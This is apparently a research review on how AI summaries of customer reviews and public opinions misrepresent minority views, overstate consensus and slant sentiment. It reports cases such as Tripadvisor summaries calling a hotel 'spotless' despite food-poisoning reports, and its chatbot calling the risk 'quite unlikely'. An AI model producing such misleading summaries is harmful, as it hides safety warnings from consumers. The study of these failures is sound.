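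All these scores depend on p_y, the share of the summary that belongs to each group. This share is easy to count when the summary copies sentences from the reviews, but when it uses new wording, someone has to decide whose opinion each phrase expresses. Zhang and colleagues automated that decision in three ways.

Zhang and colleagues' simplest method matches single words. A summary word that appears in the negative reviews counts towards the negative share, and one that appears in both negative and positive reviews counts towards both shares. This blurs the difference between a complaint such as "The rooms were not clean" and praise for the rooms, because "rooms" and "clean" match both. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect when they replaced summaries with five tweets written only by men. Word matching gave the lowest unfairness scores of the three methods, because many of the men's words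 also appeared in the women's tweets. Matching longer phrases didn't solve the problem, since over 80% of summaries then shared no phrases with their sources.

The other two methods, BERTScore and BARTScore, use language models to compare the summary's meaning with each group's text. They can match paraphrases, but they produce similarity scores rather than shares. The researchers convert the scores into shares with a formula whose "temperature" setting controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the shares. They chose 0.1 because, at that setting, BARTScore's results had a correlation of about 0.91 with human judgements of Claritin tweets. A setting that works for tweets grouped by gender may not work as well for reviews grouped by rating.

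Reviews can also be put in the wrong group. Star ratings define the groups on Amazon, so a warning in a five-star review goes into the five-star group. On Yelp, an automatic classifier assigned the sentiment. Even a summary that matched its source perfectly would not correct a grouping error.

### The results from 2023

The study covered nine language models and six datasets: two of tweets, two of reviews and two of transcripts from court hearings and debates. Three models were from OpenAI and four from the LLaMA family, and the other two were Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude. Claude summarised only the long transcripts, while the other eight models summarised reviews. The two review datasets, from Amazon and Yelp, each contained 1,500 sets of eight reviews.

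Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4's unfair rate on Amazon as 74.27% in their introduction and 74.78% in their results. The second figure is probably right, because it is the average of the three attribution methods. The average on Yelp was 39.42%. These results are now historical, but they show how much the measured rate depends on the method. The table gives the percentage of summaries that each method classed as unfair.

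| Summaries | Word matching | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Amazon | 59.9% | 72.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4, Yelp | 20.3% | 36.6% | 61.4% |
| Human references, Amazon | 95.0% | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with these | 68.3% | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| Human references, Yelp | 68.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with these | 21.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

On Amazon reviews, changing the attribution method moved GPT-4's rate by more than 30 points, while the averages for all eight models differed by less than 11 points, ranging from 73.5% to 84.4%. A small human check on Yelp reviews partly supported the automatic scores. People who traced each fact in 20 summaries to its source found 40% of GPT-4's summaries unfair, close to the automatic figure. For an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, they found 15% unfair, while the automatic figure was 43%.

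The way reviews were grouped partly explains the gap between Amazon and Yelp. Zhang and colleagues divided Amazon reviews into five groups by star rating and Yelp reviews into three by sentiment. A summary fails if any group gets less than its required share, so more groups mean more ways to fail. For example, if only one of eight equally long reviews has two stars, it makes up 12.5% of the text, and at least 10% of the summary must come from it.

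A high unfair rate also doesn't show that minorities were underrepresented, because BUR counts a shortfall for the majority too. Zhang and colleagues describe one human summary of tank top reviews as neglecting the buyers who gave four or five stars. The 74.78% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's summaries often departed from the mix of reviews, but it doesn't show how often they underrepresented complaints.

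The researchers conclude that human-written summaries were even less fair than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of the attribution methods clearly support this, but under BARTScore, the method whose setting they had checked against human judgements, the human summaries were slightly fairer on both datasets. The human writers also may not have been aiming for proportional representation. Bilal and colleagues observe that research on product reviews has generally tried to capture only the consensus. A writer with that aim could leave out a lone complaint on purpose, and a model trained on such summaries would learn to do the same.

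### Counting the reviewers covered

Proportional scores also don't account for reviewers repeating one another. If seven guests praise the clean rooms and three others each have a different complaint, a summary can cover the praise in one sentence but needs three for the complaints. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that proportional representation penalises such a summary for giving the complaints too much space, and rewards one that repeats the praise.

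Their alternative, Equal Coverage, asks how well the summary covers the reviewers in each group. They split the summary into simple claims and use an entailment model to estimate the probability that each review implies each claim. Let cₖ be the average probability for the reviews in group k, c the average for all reviews and K the number of groups. Then

EC = (1/K) Σₖ |cₖ − c|

and a lower score means a fairer summary.

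In the ten hotel reviews, suppose that the seven guests who found the rooms clean form a positive group, the other three form a negative group, and each implication is either yes or no. A summary that mentions only clean rooms and night noise has an Equal Coverage score of 0.20, where lower means more equal. Adding the dirty room lowers the score to 0.08, and adding the food poisoning lowers it to 0.02. By this measure, the summary now covers both groups almost equally, even though three of its four claims are complaints and the negative group makes up only three-tenths of the reviewers. Including the food poisoning therefore improves the score, but any other complaint that only one of the three had made would improve it by the same amount.

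Li and colleagues tested thirteen language models on sets of eight Amazon reviews, which they grouped as negative, neutral or positive. The scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.068 for Mixtral, an open model, to 0.088 for the smallest Llama 2 model. GPT-4 scored 0.079. COOP, the vector-averaging system, did much worse at 0.146.

Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.062 on Equal Coverage, better than every model, but that doesn't make them good summaries. A detail that only one reviewer mentions covers hardly anyone in any group, so the differences between groups stay small. A summary made up entirely of hallucinations would cover nobody and get a perfect score of zero, so Equal Coverage is informative only alongside a check that the reviews support the summary's claims.

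A second measure from the same work, Coverage Parity, checks whether summaries lean the same way across many products. It averages each group's differences in coverage over the whole dataset before taking absolute values, so a lean towards praise for one product can cancel a lean towards complaints for another. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) applied both measures to small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Before any retraining, the models' Equal Coverage scores on Amazon reviews were about 0.08 and their Coverage Parity scores were 0.02 to 0.03. Individual summaries were quite uneven, but most of the unevenness cancelled out across products.

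That does not rule out a bias towards the majority. In the 2024 test data, negative, neutral and positive reviews each dominated the same number of products, and the 2025 work also balanced its data by sentiment. A model that always overrepresented the majority opinion would give too much weight to complaints for some products and to praise for others. These biases would largely cancel out in Coverage Parity, even though the minority opinion was underrepresented for every product.

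### Overall similarity can hide a missing view

Another common check compares the overall meaning of a summary with that of its source. Huang and colleagues tested whether this check reveals missing views, using 178 groups of tweets about three pandemic topics. They trained a classifier to label each tweet and summary sentence as supporting, opposing or neutral, then compared which stances appeared in the source and the summary, ignoring how common each stance was.

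A summary can apparently resemble the average tweet while leaving out the people who disagreed. Hybrid TF-IDF, an extractive method based on word frequencies, produced the summaries closest in overall meaning to the tweets on all three topics. On face masks, it scored 0.90 for similarity but only 0.37 for covering the different stances, while BART scored 0.84 and 0.81.

The same caution applies to the sampling results from Marozzo and Iannicelli. Summaries of 20 selected reviews or posts reached a similarity of 0.85 to 0.87 with summaries of the full set, and they regard values above 0.8 as equivalent in meaning. One missing sentence about food poisoning might hardly change such a score. The full-set summary could also have omitted the warning, and then omitting it from the sample summary would not lower the score.

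### Newer models and public deliberation

These fairness scores for reviews cover models released up to 2024. The closest evidence on later models comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on Americans' opinions about policy and social questions rather than on reviews.

For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. Those who said yes formed the minority group. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

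Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, regardless of how the people who wrote them saw them. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

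The two methods picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many self-described minority opinions were hesitant; one participant, for example, was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. A summariser might omit such a comment because it is vague rather than rare. The unusual opinions that the software found more closely resemble the food poisoning report. One participant, for example, used AI for help with fermenting kombucha.

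The gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of about 0.48. But the pattern appeared under two quite different definitions of a minority, and in models that had received every opinion, so sampling cannot explain it. The more likely causes are the choice of what to include and how to word it. Summarizing hotel reviews involves the same two steps, but the gap could be quite different in size, because a guest who fell ill usually describes something more concrete than a doubt about tariffs.

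## Do summaries overstate how far reviewers agree?

A summary can include a minority opinion and still mislead readers about how many people hold it. In the ten hotel reviews, seven guests found the rooms clean and one found them dirty. "A few guests found the rooms dirty" uses the wrong quantifier, because only one guest did. "Guests disliked the rooms" gives the wrong overall verdict. "Guests found the rooms acceptable" replaces the disagreement with a middle view that nobody expressed.

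A test for one of these faults can miss the others. Counting reviews will expose many wrong quantifiers, and comparing the summary's tone with the average review will expose a wrong verdict. Neither test reliably detects smoothing, because a lukewarm summary can match the average of positive and negative reviews. The faults also don't always exaggerate agreement. A summary that says "a few guests found the rooms dirty" when most did makes opinion look more divided than it was.

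### How many people are "a few reviewers"?

The GPT-3.5 summary attributed one guest's remark about location to "a few reviewers", which looks worse beside the reviews, some of which Bhaskar and colleagues reproduce. One guest thought the location could not be better, and another put the hotel about ten minutes from Disney. The guest who had to drive everywhere added that this was "all part of the fun", but the summary left out that good humour.

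The wrong quantifier probably did less harm here than the generalisation that the hotel was not centrally located. Each hotel in this dataset has 100 reviews, so reporting one reviewer as three, for example, raises the apparent prevalence from 1% to only 3%. In a set of ten reviews, the same mistake would raise it from 10% to 30%.

Bhaskar and colleagues also rated whether summaries conveyed which of two opposing opinions was more popular. GPT-3.5 scored 2.95 to 2.99 out of 3 on hotels and 2.89 to 2.95 on products and local businesses, while the older FewSum scored 2.32. GPT-3.5 therefore nearly always identified the more popular opinion. But the rating doesn't measure whether a summary conveys the size of the majority, so "Most guests liked the breakfast" would pass whether 55% or 95% of them did.

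Earlier systems had trouble with quantifiers too. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) describes a model that could not reliably use phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers" accurately, especially for drawbacks that few people mentioned. The reviews behind such drawbacks are hard to find in a large collection during training, so a model can learn the phrase without being given the reviews that would justify it.

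Vague quantifiers are also hard to mark as right or wrong. In *VAQUUM* (2025), participants rated how well different quantifiers suited pictures of varying numbers of objects. As the number rose, the ratings for "few" and "a few" fell, and those for "some" fell more gradually. Participants differed moderately in their ratings. Readers probably also differ over how many guests "some guests" means, though the study used pictures rather than reviews. A checker can count reviews to test "all", "most" or "one guest", but no count clearly separates a correct "some" from an incorrect one.

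### Comparing the verdict with the critics' scores

The most detailed test of overall verdicts, *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), uses about 244,000 critics' reviews of 9,095 films from Rotten Tomatoes. Each film has a short summary by the site's staff and a Tomatometer score, the percentage of reviews that staff classed as positive.

They reasoned that a summary's sentiment should reflect the average sentiment of the reviews. If zᵢⱼ is the sentiment of critic j's review of film i, and the film has n reviews, the target is

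zᵢ = (zᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂ + … + zᵢₙ) / n

If each positive review counts as 1 and each negative one as 0, this target equals the Tomatometer score. To measure the sentiment of the summaries, the researchers trained a separate language model on film-review phrases that people had rated for sentiment. They then calculated how closely its scores for the summaries followed the Tomatometer.

The correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match, was 0.836 for the staff's summaries, 0.900 for GPT-4, and 0.780 for PRIMERA, a model designed to summarise several documents together. QT, an extractive system that picks representative sentences from the reviews, reached 0.788. AceSum had made very few unsupported claims about hotels but reached only 0.439, so a system's summaries can apparently be well supported and still convey the overall verdict poorly.

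GPT-4's lead over the human writers is less impressive than it looks. Its summaries averaged 133 tokens, about four times as long as the human ones, which gave the sentiment model more text to score. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 for an "opinionated" summary, and strong opinions are probably easier to score. The researchers were not entirely sure why GPT-4 did so well.

The sentiment scores are rough. One machine-written summary of the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan* said its few laughs almost made up for its stale jokes, and scored 0.243. Another said the film had its moments but called the jokes embarrassingly crass, and scored 0.434. Many readers would find the two about equally unfavourable. Such errors matter less when averaged over hundreds of films, but they make a single summary's score unreliable.

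The correlation can also be high when the summaries are systematically wrong. It shows that better-reviewed films get more positive summaries, but it would not change if every summary's sentiment rose by the same amount or moved proportionally closer to the middle. If the Tomatometer scores ran from 0 to 1 and the summaries' sentiment only from 0.4 to 0.6, the correlation could still be perfect.

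### Shuffling and deleting reviews

DeYoung and colleagues then changed the input in two ways. They first shuffled the reviews, which should make no difference, since the critics' overall opinion doesn't depend on their order. They tried 100 random orders for each film and measured the sentiment of every summary. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on only 100 inputs, with ten orders each.

The summaries' sentiment changed when the reviews were reordered, and for most systems it varied fairly widely. It varied less for GPT-4, and QT ignores order by design. Some of GPT-4's variation may have been unrelated to order, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

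Newer evidence on order is mixed. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion and asked for an overview that fairly represented all sides. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Across all six possible orders, the summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was small, with position accounting for 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and it did not appear clearly in measures of shared wording or of how well the articles supported the summaries.

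By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports no meaningful effect of order on summaries of public opinions. The first of many short opinions probably has less influence than the first of three long articles. Summarizing only a few long reviews may be closer to Ma's experiment.

The other change that DeYoung and colleagues made should have altered the summaries. They took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive reviews, then 20%, and so on until none remained. They then did the same with the negative ones. For a film with ten positive and ten negative reviews, removing half of the positive ones lowers the positive share from 50% to 33%. A summary that reflected the reviews would become less favourable by a similar amount.

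Most summaries changed too little when the opinions in the reviews shifted. The models tended to switch between favourable and unfavourable verdicts and to miss smaller changes. A set of reviews that leans only slightly one way can therefore get a summary that leans strongly, which overstates how far the reviewers agree.

The table shows the results as R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for. A value of 1 would mean that the summaries' sentiment followed the reviews' sentiment perfectly.

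| Summaries | R², original reviews | R², altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.697 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT (copies sentences) | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 |

GPT-4 fell from first place to below PRIMERA and Flan-T5-XL, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers had trained on the film data. Only GPT-4's drop is large in this table, and two systems improved slightly, although DeYoung and colleagues describe a substantial drop in performance overall.

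The researchers offer two possible explanations, both presented as speculation. The models may have memorised the original staff summaries during training, or deleting strongly worded reviews may have made the task harder. Memorisation would fit GPT-4's results well, because its prompt included the film's title. If GPT-4 had memorised that critics were divided over *The Fifth Element*, it might still have written a mixed summary after the researchers removed the praise.

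The choice of films may also have contributed to GPT-4's drop, since the altered sets came only from films with mixed reviews, while the original sets included films that nearly everyone loved or hated. But PRIMERA's performance dropped very little with the same change in films, so this probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4's drop.

Neither of GPT-4's figures is a reliable estimate for reviews of an ordinary hotel. The 0.808 figure may be too optimistic because the model is unlikely to remember a little-known hotel's reputation, but 0.457 may be too pessimistic because the reviews would not contradict anything the model remembered.

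The researchers ran a similar test on summaries of clinical trials, removing trials so that the combined evidence pointed to a different conclusion. GPT-4's summaries matched the correct conclusion in 64% of the original cases and 53% of the altered ones. This evidence is weaker because the automatic check agreed with the statistical result for only 69% of human-written summaries, and the altered cases came only from reviews with conflicting trials.

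### What an average cannot show

Suppose ten critics rate a film from 0 to 1. Five give it 0.9 and five give it 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Another film gets 0.5 from all ten. A fair summary would describe the first film as divisive and the second as mediocre. A test based on the average would accept "a middling film" as a summary of both.

The Tomatometer also doesn't show how much critics liked a film. It counts each review only as positive or negative, so a film scores 100% whether every critic mildly liked it or adored it. DeYoung and colleagues write that a summary should reflect both the average and the range of the critics' opinions, but their tests measure only overall sentiment.

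Aghaebe and colleagues tried to measure the disagreement directly, also with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They had GPT-4.1 rate summaries from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including contrast (whether the summary stated the critics' disagreements) and prevalence (whether it conveyed how common each opinion was). When the models combined all of a film's reviews into one summary, GPT-5 scored 6.66 for contrast and 6.83 for prevalence, while the smallest Llama model scored 1.18 and 1.31.

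The Llama scores reflect faulty output as well as smoothing. The researchers read summaries for 50 films and found that the Llama models often omitted disagreements, but also that some of their output was incomplete or unusable. GPT-5 most consistently separated majority from minority views.

Contrast scores depended on the prompt as well as the model. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 6.36 for contrast when it combined the reviews directly, but 2.66 when it first answered questions about the reviews and then wrote a summary from the answers. Answers that describe only the main view of each aspect would leave little disagreement for the final summary to report.

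Contrast was also the lowest of the four disagreement-related scores for every model and method. The other three covered the range of opinions, whether each was positive or negative, and how common each was. This suggests that a summary can mention the right topics in roughly the right tone and still fail to state that reviewers disagreed. The evidence is not conclusive, because a language model assigned the scores and some of the gaps were small.

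In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, models summarising opinions on public questions did better than average on tipping, where views were concentrated, and had more trouble capturing the wide range of views on social media influencers. Questions with two clear sides were easier for 11 of the 18 models. A dispute over whether a hotel room is clean may therefore be easier to summarise than reviews from guests who each wanted something different from their stay.

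A model may overstate agreement even when told not to. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three AI tools on research about storms. The prompt forbade them to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. One of the resulting literature reviews still described an "absolute consensus", a phrase that an expert assessor challenged. This is a single case, and scientific articles differ from customer reviews.

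### Too positive or too critical?

Many people expect AI summaries to be too positive. Nayeem and Rafiei suspected that polite wording softened complaints in hotel summaries. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, argues that training models to be helpful and safe could make their summaries more positive. The effect should be strongest, it argues, for poorly rated products with few reviews, where the model has less evidence. This is plausible, and researchers can test it by comparing the tone of summaries with ratings across many products.

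Measurements on individual reviews suggest that summaries shift sentiment towards neutral more than towards positive. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews individually. They used GPT-4o mini to label each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the review's in 14.5% to 16% of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

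About two-thirds to four-fifths of these changes were from positive or negative to neutral. Each summary covered only one review, so disagreement between reviewers did not cause the softening. Some of the changes may be labelling errors, and the models are small or old by current standards.

Changes from positive to neutral were the most common, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to downplay praise. That may be true in absolute numbers, but praise wasn't necessarily more likely than criticism to be softened. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.4% of all reviews went from positive to neutral and 3.9% from negative to neutral. If, for example, 800 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 100 were negative, the model would have neutralised about 9% of the positive reviews and 39% of the negative ones. Without the real proportions, the figures could fit either a bias against praise or a bias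 against complaints.

Summaries on real shopping sites have also exaggerated criticism. Amazon began using AI summaries of customer reviews in August 2023, and Bloomberg journalists examined dozens of them later that year. *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), a Bloomberg article republished by The Star, describes the summaries as inconsistent, with some highlighting criticism and others leaving it out.

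Bloomberg gives the example, also reported by the payments news site PYMNTS, of a board game with an average rating of 4.7 stars. Its three-sentence summary included the line "some customers have mixed opinions on ease of use", although only 1% of reviews criticised its ease of use. If the game had 2,000 reviews, 20 people would have made this criticism, so "some customers" would be literally true, but readers of such a short summary could easily think the complaint was common. "About 1% of reviews criticise its ease of use" would take no more space and would let readers judge how much the complaint mattered.

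## What have these errors done to people who rely on the summaries?

A summary that exaggerates criticism, like the one of the board game, mainly hurts the seller, while one that leaves out a warning puts the customer at risk. Evidence about customers comes from a consumer investigation of hotels, experiments on buying decisions, and studies of sales and ratings after sites introduced summaries. None of it follows a traveller from reading a faulty summary to a bad stay, so anyone estimating the harm has to combine evidence from different sources.

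### The Tripadvisor investigation

In July 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? published an investigation of the AI summaries at the top of Tripadvisor's hotel pages. Its main case was the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star resort in Cape Verde. Tripadvisor's summary described the cleanliness as "spotless" and the restaurants as earning "rave reviews". In the reviews, one guest reported raw chicken, another posted photographs of flies and birds in the buffet food, and a third reported seeing dead mice near a seating area.

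Which? found 102 mentions of food poisoning at the hotel in March 2026. Kate Pasola, who wrote about the investigation for the organisation's travel magazine, notes that this doesn't necessarily mean 102 sick guests. Of the 32 one- and two-star reviews the hotel received between December 2025 and April 2026, 14 reported that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill with food poisoning. At least 412 holidaymakers who say they became ill after staying there have joined a group legal action. The hotel chain, RIU, replied that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside consultants certify them.

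The investigation found similar contrasts at other hotels.

| Hotel | What some guests reported | Tripadvisor's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Riu Palace Santa Maria, Cape Verde | Food poisoning, raw chicken, birds in the buffet | "Spotless" |
| Garza Blanca, Cancún | Illness, including in a wedding party | "Immaculate cleanliness" |
| Occidental Caribe, Dominican Republic | Illness in half of a 68-person wedding party, a smell of sewage | "Inconsistent" cleanliness, "maintenance issues" |
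| Kaia Coracesium, Turkey | Repeated sexual harassment by male staff | "Friendly" service, with lapses "noted by a few" |

The word "spotless" overstates how much guests agreed, but it is not necessarily a hallucination, because other guests may have praised the cleaning. The missing illness reports are an omission. The Occidental Caribe summary does mention problems, but too vaguely for a reader to guess how serious they were.

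The Turkish case is harder to classify. Two guests wrote that a male staff member had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details, in one case up the stairs to her room. Pasola takes the phrase about lapses as a sign that Tripadvisor's system detected these reports but understated them. That is possible, but the phrase could equally refer to slow waiters, in which case the summary left out the harassment. We would need to see the reviews the phrase was based on to know which is true.

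Which? also asked Ollie, Tripadvisor's chat assistant, about the risk of food poisoning at the Riu Palace. Ollie's answer was "quite unlikely". This seems a worse failure than the summary's omission of food poisoning, because limited space can't excuse the answer to a direct question. Tripadvisor said it was looking into cases where Ollie had used reviews of the wrong hotel, so faulty retrieval may have caused some of its errors.

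Google's overview of the Riu Palace, by contrast, mentioned "outbreaks of illness" and concerns about birds in the buffet. For the Britannia International in London, Google's overview included guests' complaints of "filthy" conditions, while Tripadvisor's said that guests often praised the clean rooms. These examples show that a short overview can include a warning, but two hotels are too few to show that Google's overviews are better in general, and the two companies may have worked from different text. Google's overview also described Britannia as frequently rated among the worst hotel chains in the UK, which sounds more like a survey result than a guest's opinion. A summariser that used only reviews might have had no basis for saying this.

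### Tripadvisor's method and its reply

Tripadvisor told Which? that its system identifies the most common themes in recent reviews and turns them into a short overview. It updates the summaries monthly from the previous 12 months of reviews and treats all reviews equally, whatever their rating. In a statement that Pasola quotes, the company acknowledged that serious but relatively rare issues might not emerge as a dominant theme.

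This method could leave out the food poisoning even when working as designed. Suppose the hotel had 2,000 reviews in the past year and 102 of them mentioned food poisoning. That is about 5%, probably well below the share that mentioned the pool, the staff or the beach. Treating all ratings equally would not help, because a report of a hospital stay would count the same as a remark about the pool. The 12-month limit is a less likely cause, since many of the complaints were recent.

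Frequency is a weaker explanation for the word "spotless". A frequency rule would favour praise that most guests shared, but "most guests found the hotel clean" would have conveyed that. The system may also have counted the illness reports under food or cleanliness, where praise outnumbered them. Tripadvisor doesn't describe its method in enough detail to tell whether it did.

Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation. It said the summaries are snapshots and not a replacement for reviews, that travellers can click through to the quotes behind each element, and that it had hidden no reviews. Anyone who scrolled down could have found the warnings, but summaries may change how much people read. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the booking site Trip.com in which summaries shifted users from reading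 detailed reviews to looking at more hotels. If Tripadvisor's users behave similarly, fewer of them will see a warning that appears only in the reviews.

The company also said that its systems automatically remove the summary from a listing whose reviews warn of serious safety incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault". This safeguard resembles the severity-based standard, except that it removes the whole summary instead of adding the warning. It may prevent some of the worst omissions, but Which?'s examples do not show how often it works, because a hotel whose summary had been removed could not be among them.

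The safeguard did not remove the Riu Palace summary, even though one guest whose family fell ill had written that the place could take lives. Food poisoning and harassment are not among the company's three examples, so the rule may not cover them. It is also possible that the rule covers them and the safeguard missed these reviews.

### From selected hotels to a larger sample

The Which? cases are good evidence that Tripadvisor's summaries can omit serious warnings. But Which? selected the cases, so they don't show how often this happens. Five bad summaries could come from a search of five hotels or five hundred. The investigation also doesn't identify any guest who booked because of a summary, and some of the illness may predate the summaries, so it can't show how many people the omissions have harmed.

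*Soft Deception by Design*, the presentation that predicts overly positive summaries, tests this prediction on a broader sample, comparing the summaries for 905 Tripadvisor hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 reviews. On a tone scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. As predicted, the gap was larger for hotels with lower ratings or fewer reviews, reaching about 0.45 for low-quality hotels.

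These results fit the argument, but the measure could produce a similar gap by itself. The researchers used VADER, a program that adds up scores for positive and negative words and compresses the total, x, into a score

s = x / √(x² + 15)

Suppose six of a hotel's ten reviews score 0.9 and four score −0.6, for an average of 0.30. Its summary has six words of praise worth 2 points each and four words of complaint worth −2 each, for a total of 4, which converts to a score of 0.72. The summary scores 0.42 higher than the reviews even though both have the same proportions of praise and complaint. Some of Tripadvisor's summaries are surely too positive, as the Which? cases show, but the data from the 905 hotels don't measure by how much.

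The presentation also argues that such summaries could meet the US Federal Trade Commission's test for deception, which covers practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This is the researchers' argument, not a commission ruling, and it relies heavily on the sentiment gap.

### Effects on what people buy

A misleading summary does harm only if it changes what someone does. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether summaries have this effect by adding a human experiment to their work on Amazon reviews. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or generated summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. In their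 replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that people were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

The published abstract reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%. In relative terms, people were about 62% more likely to buy (84 / 52 ≈ 1.62).

The larger problem is that the researchers used only cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a university news release, describes these examples as extreme. They were also rare. In the earlier version of the work, Alessa and colleagues tested four models, and for each one only about 4% of the Amazon summaries became more positive in this way. If those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase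 would be about 1.3 points. The rest probably had some effect, because changes from positive to neutral were more common and may have put buyers off, but the experiment did not include those changes.

The news release also states that summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. The abstract gives 26.42%, which is the average across six models and two kinds of text, Amazon reviews and news interviews. For the Amazon reviews alone, the average across the six models is 22.4%.

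No group read an accurate summary, so some of the difference may come from reading a short text instead of a long review. The choices were also hypothetical. Assuming two equal groups, the reported result implies about 660 choices, or roughly nine per person, and the statistical test seems to have treated them all as independent. The evidence is therefore less certain than the test result indicates. Still, a 32-point gap is large, and a summary with the wrong verdict can probably change a decision.

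Readers may be less influenced by a summary when they know a machine wrote it. In three experiments with 764 participants, Jia, Chi and Chi (2024) found that people trusted hotel review summaries more when the source was human, and that this trust increased their intention to book. But when the reviews were negative, booking intentions did not differ significantly between the two sources.

Summaries appear to increase sales on real sites. Wang and colleagues found higher purchase rates in their experiment on Trip.com. Wang and Wang reached the same conclusion in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, using data on 3,781 Amazon products between February 2023 and February 2024, and found a stronger effect for products with higher ratings. Neither result is evidence of harm, because an accurate summary can also give a hesitant customer the confidence to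 buy.

*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, by Zhai and Ching (2026), comes closer to linking a fault in the summaries to buyers' losses. They say Amazon's system first extracts the keywords that reviewers mention most often, then judges the tone of the reviews that mention them, so reviews without those keywords don't affect the summary. Fake reviews tend to be long, positive and similar to one another, so they are more likely to contain the common keywords.

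For example, suppose a torch has 80 genuine reviews and 20 fake ones. All the fake reviews praise the battery. Only 20 of the genuine reviews mention it, ten praising it and ten complaining. Fake reviews are a fifth of the total but half of those that mention the battery, and they raise the share of praise for it from 50% to 75%. Checking whether the reviews support the summary's claims would not detect the problem, because the fake reviews support them.

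After Amazon introduced its summaries, the sales ranks of products more likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20% relative to other products, while those of products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by around 10%. Zhai and Ching could not identify every fake review, so they relied on signs such as the seller and the product's grade on a review-checking site. In support of their explanation, they found that summaries of expensive suspect products, for which fake reviews cost more to buy, were not unusually positive. The link to sales is less certain, and they conclude only that the bias may have improved the ranks. Some customers probably bought worse products as a result, but sales ranks don't measure whether they regretted it.

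### Ratings after the stay

Guests' ratings offer a more direct sign of regret. Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and colleagues studied them on Ctrip, a travel site that began introducing AI summaries for selected hotels in late 2023. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier*, describes their study, which appeared in the August 2026 issue of *Tourism Management*. Ctrip introduced the summaries at different times in different cities, so the researchers could compare hotels that already had them with hotels that were still waiting, using reviews from five cities. They calculated

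effect = (change in ratings where summaries appeared) − (change in ratings where they had not yet appeared)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the season. This works only if ratings in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

After the summaries appeared, average ratings fell and individual ratings varied more, which the researchers interpret as lower satisfaction with the booking decision. In a separate randomised experiment, participants who saw positively slanted summaries expected more of their trip, though the effect on expectations about objective facts, such as distance, was limited. Guests with higher expectations may be more easily disappointed, which could explain the lower ratings. Nordqvist reports the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is unclear whether the fall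 in ratings would matter much to a traveller.

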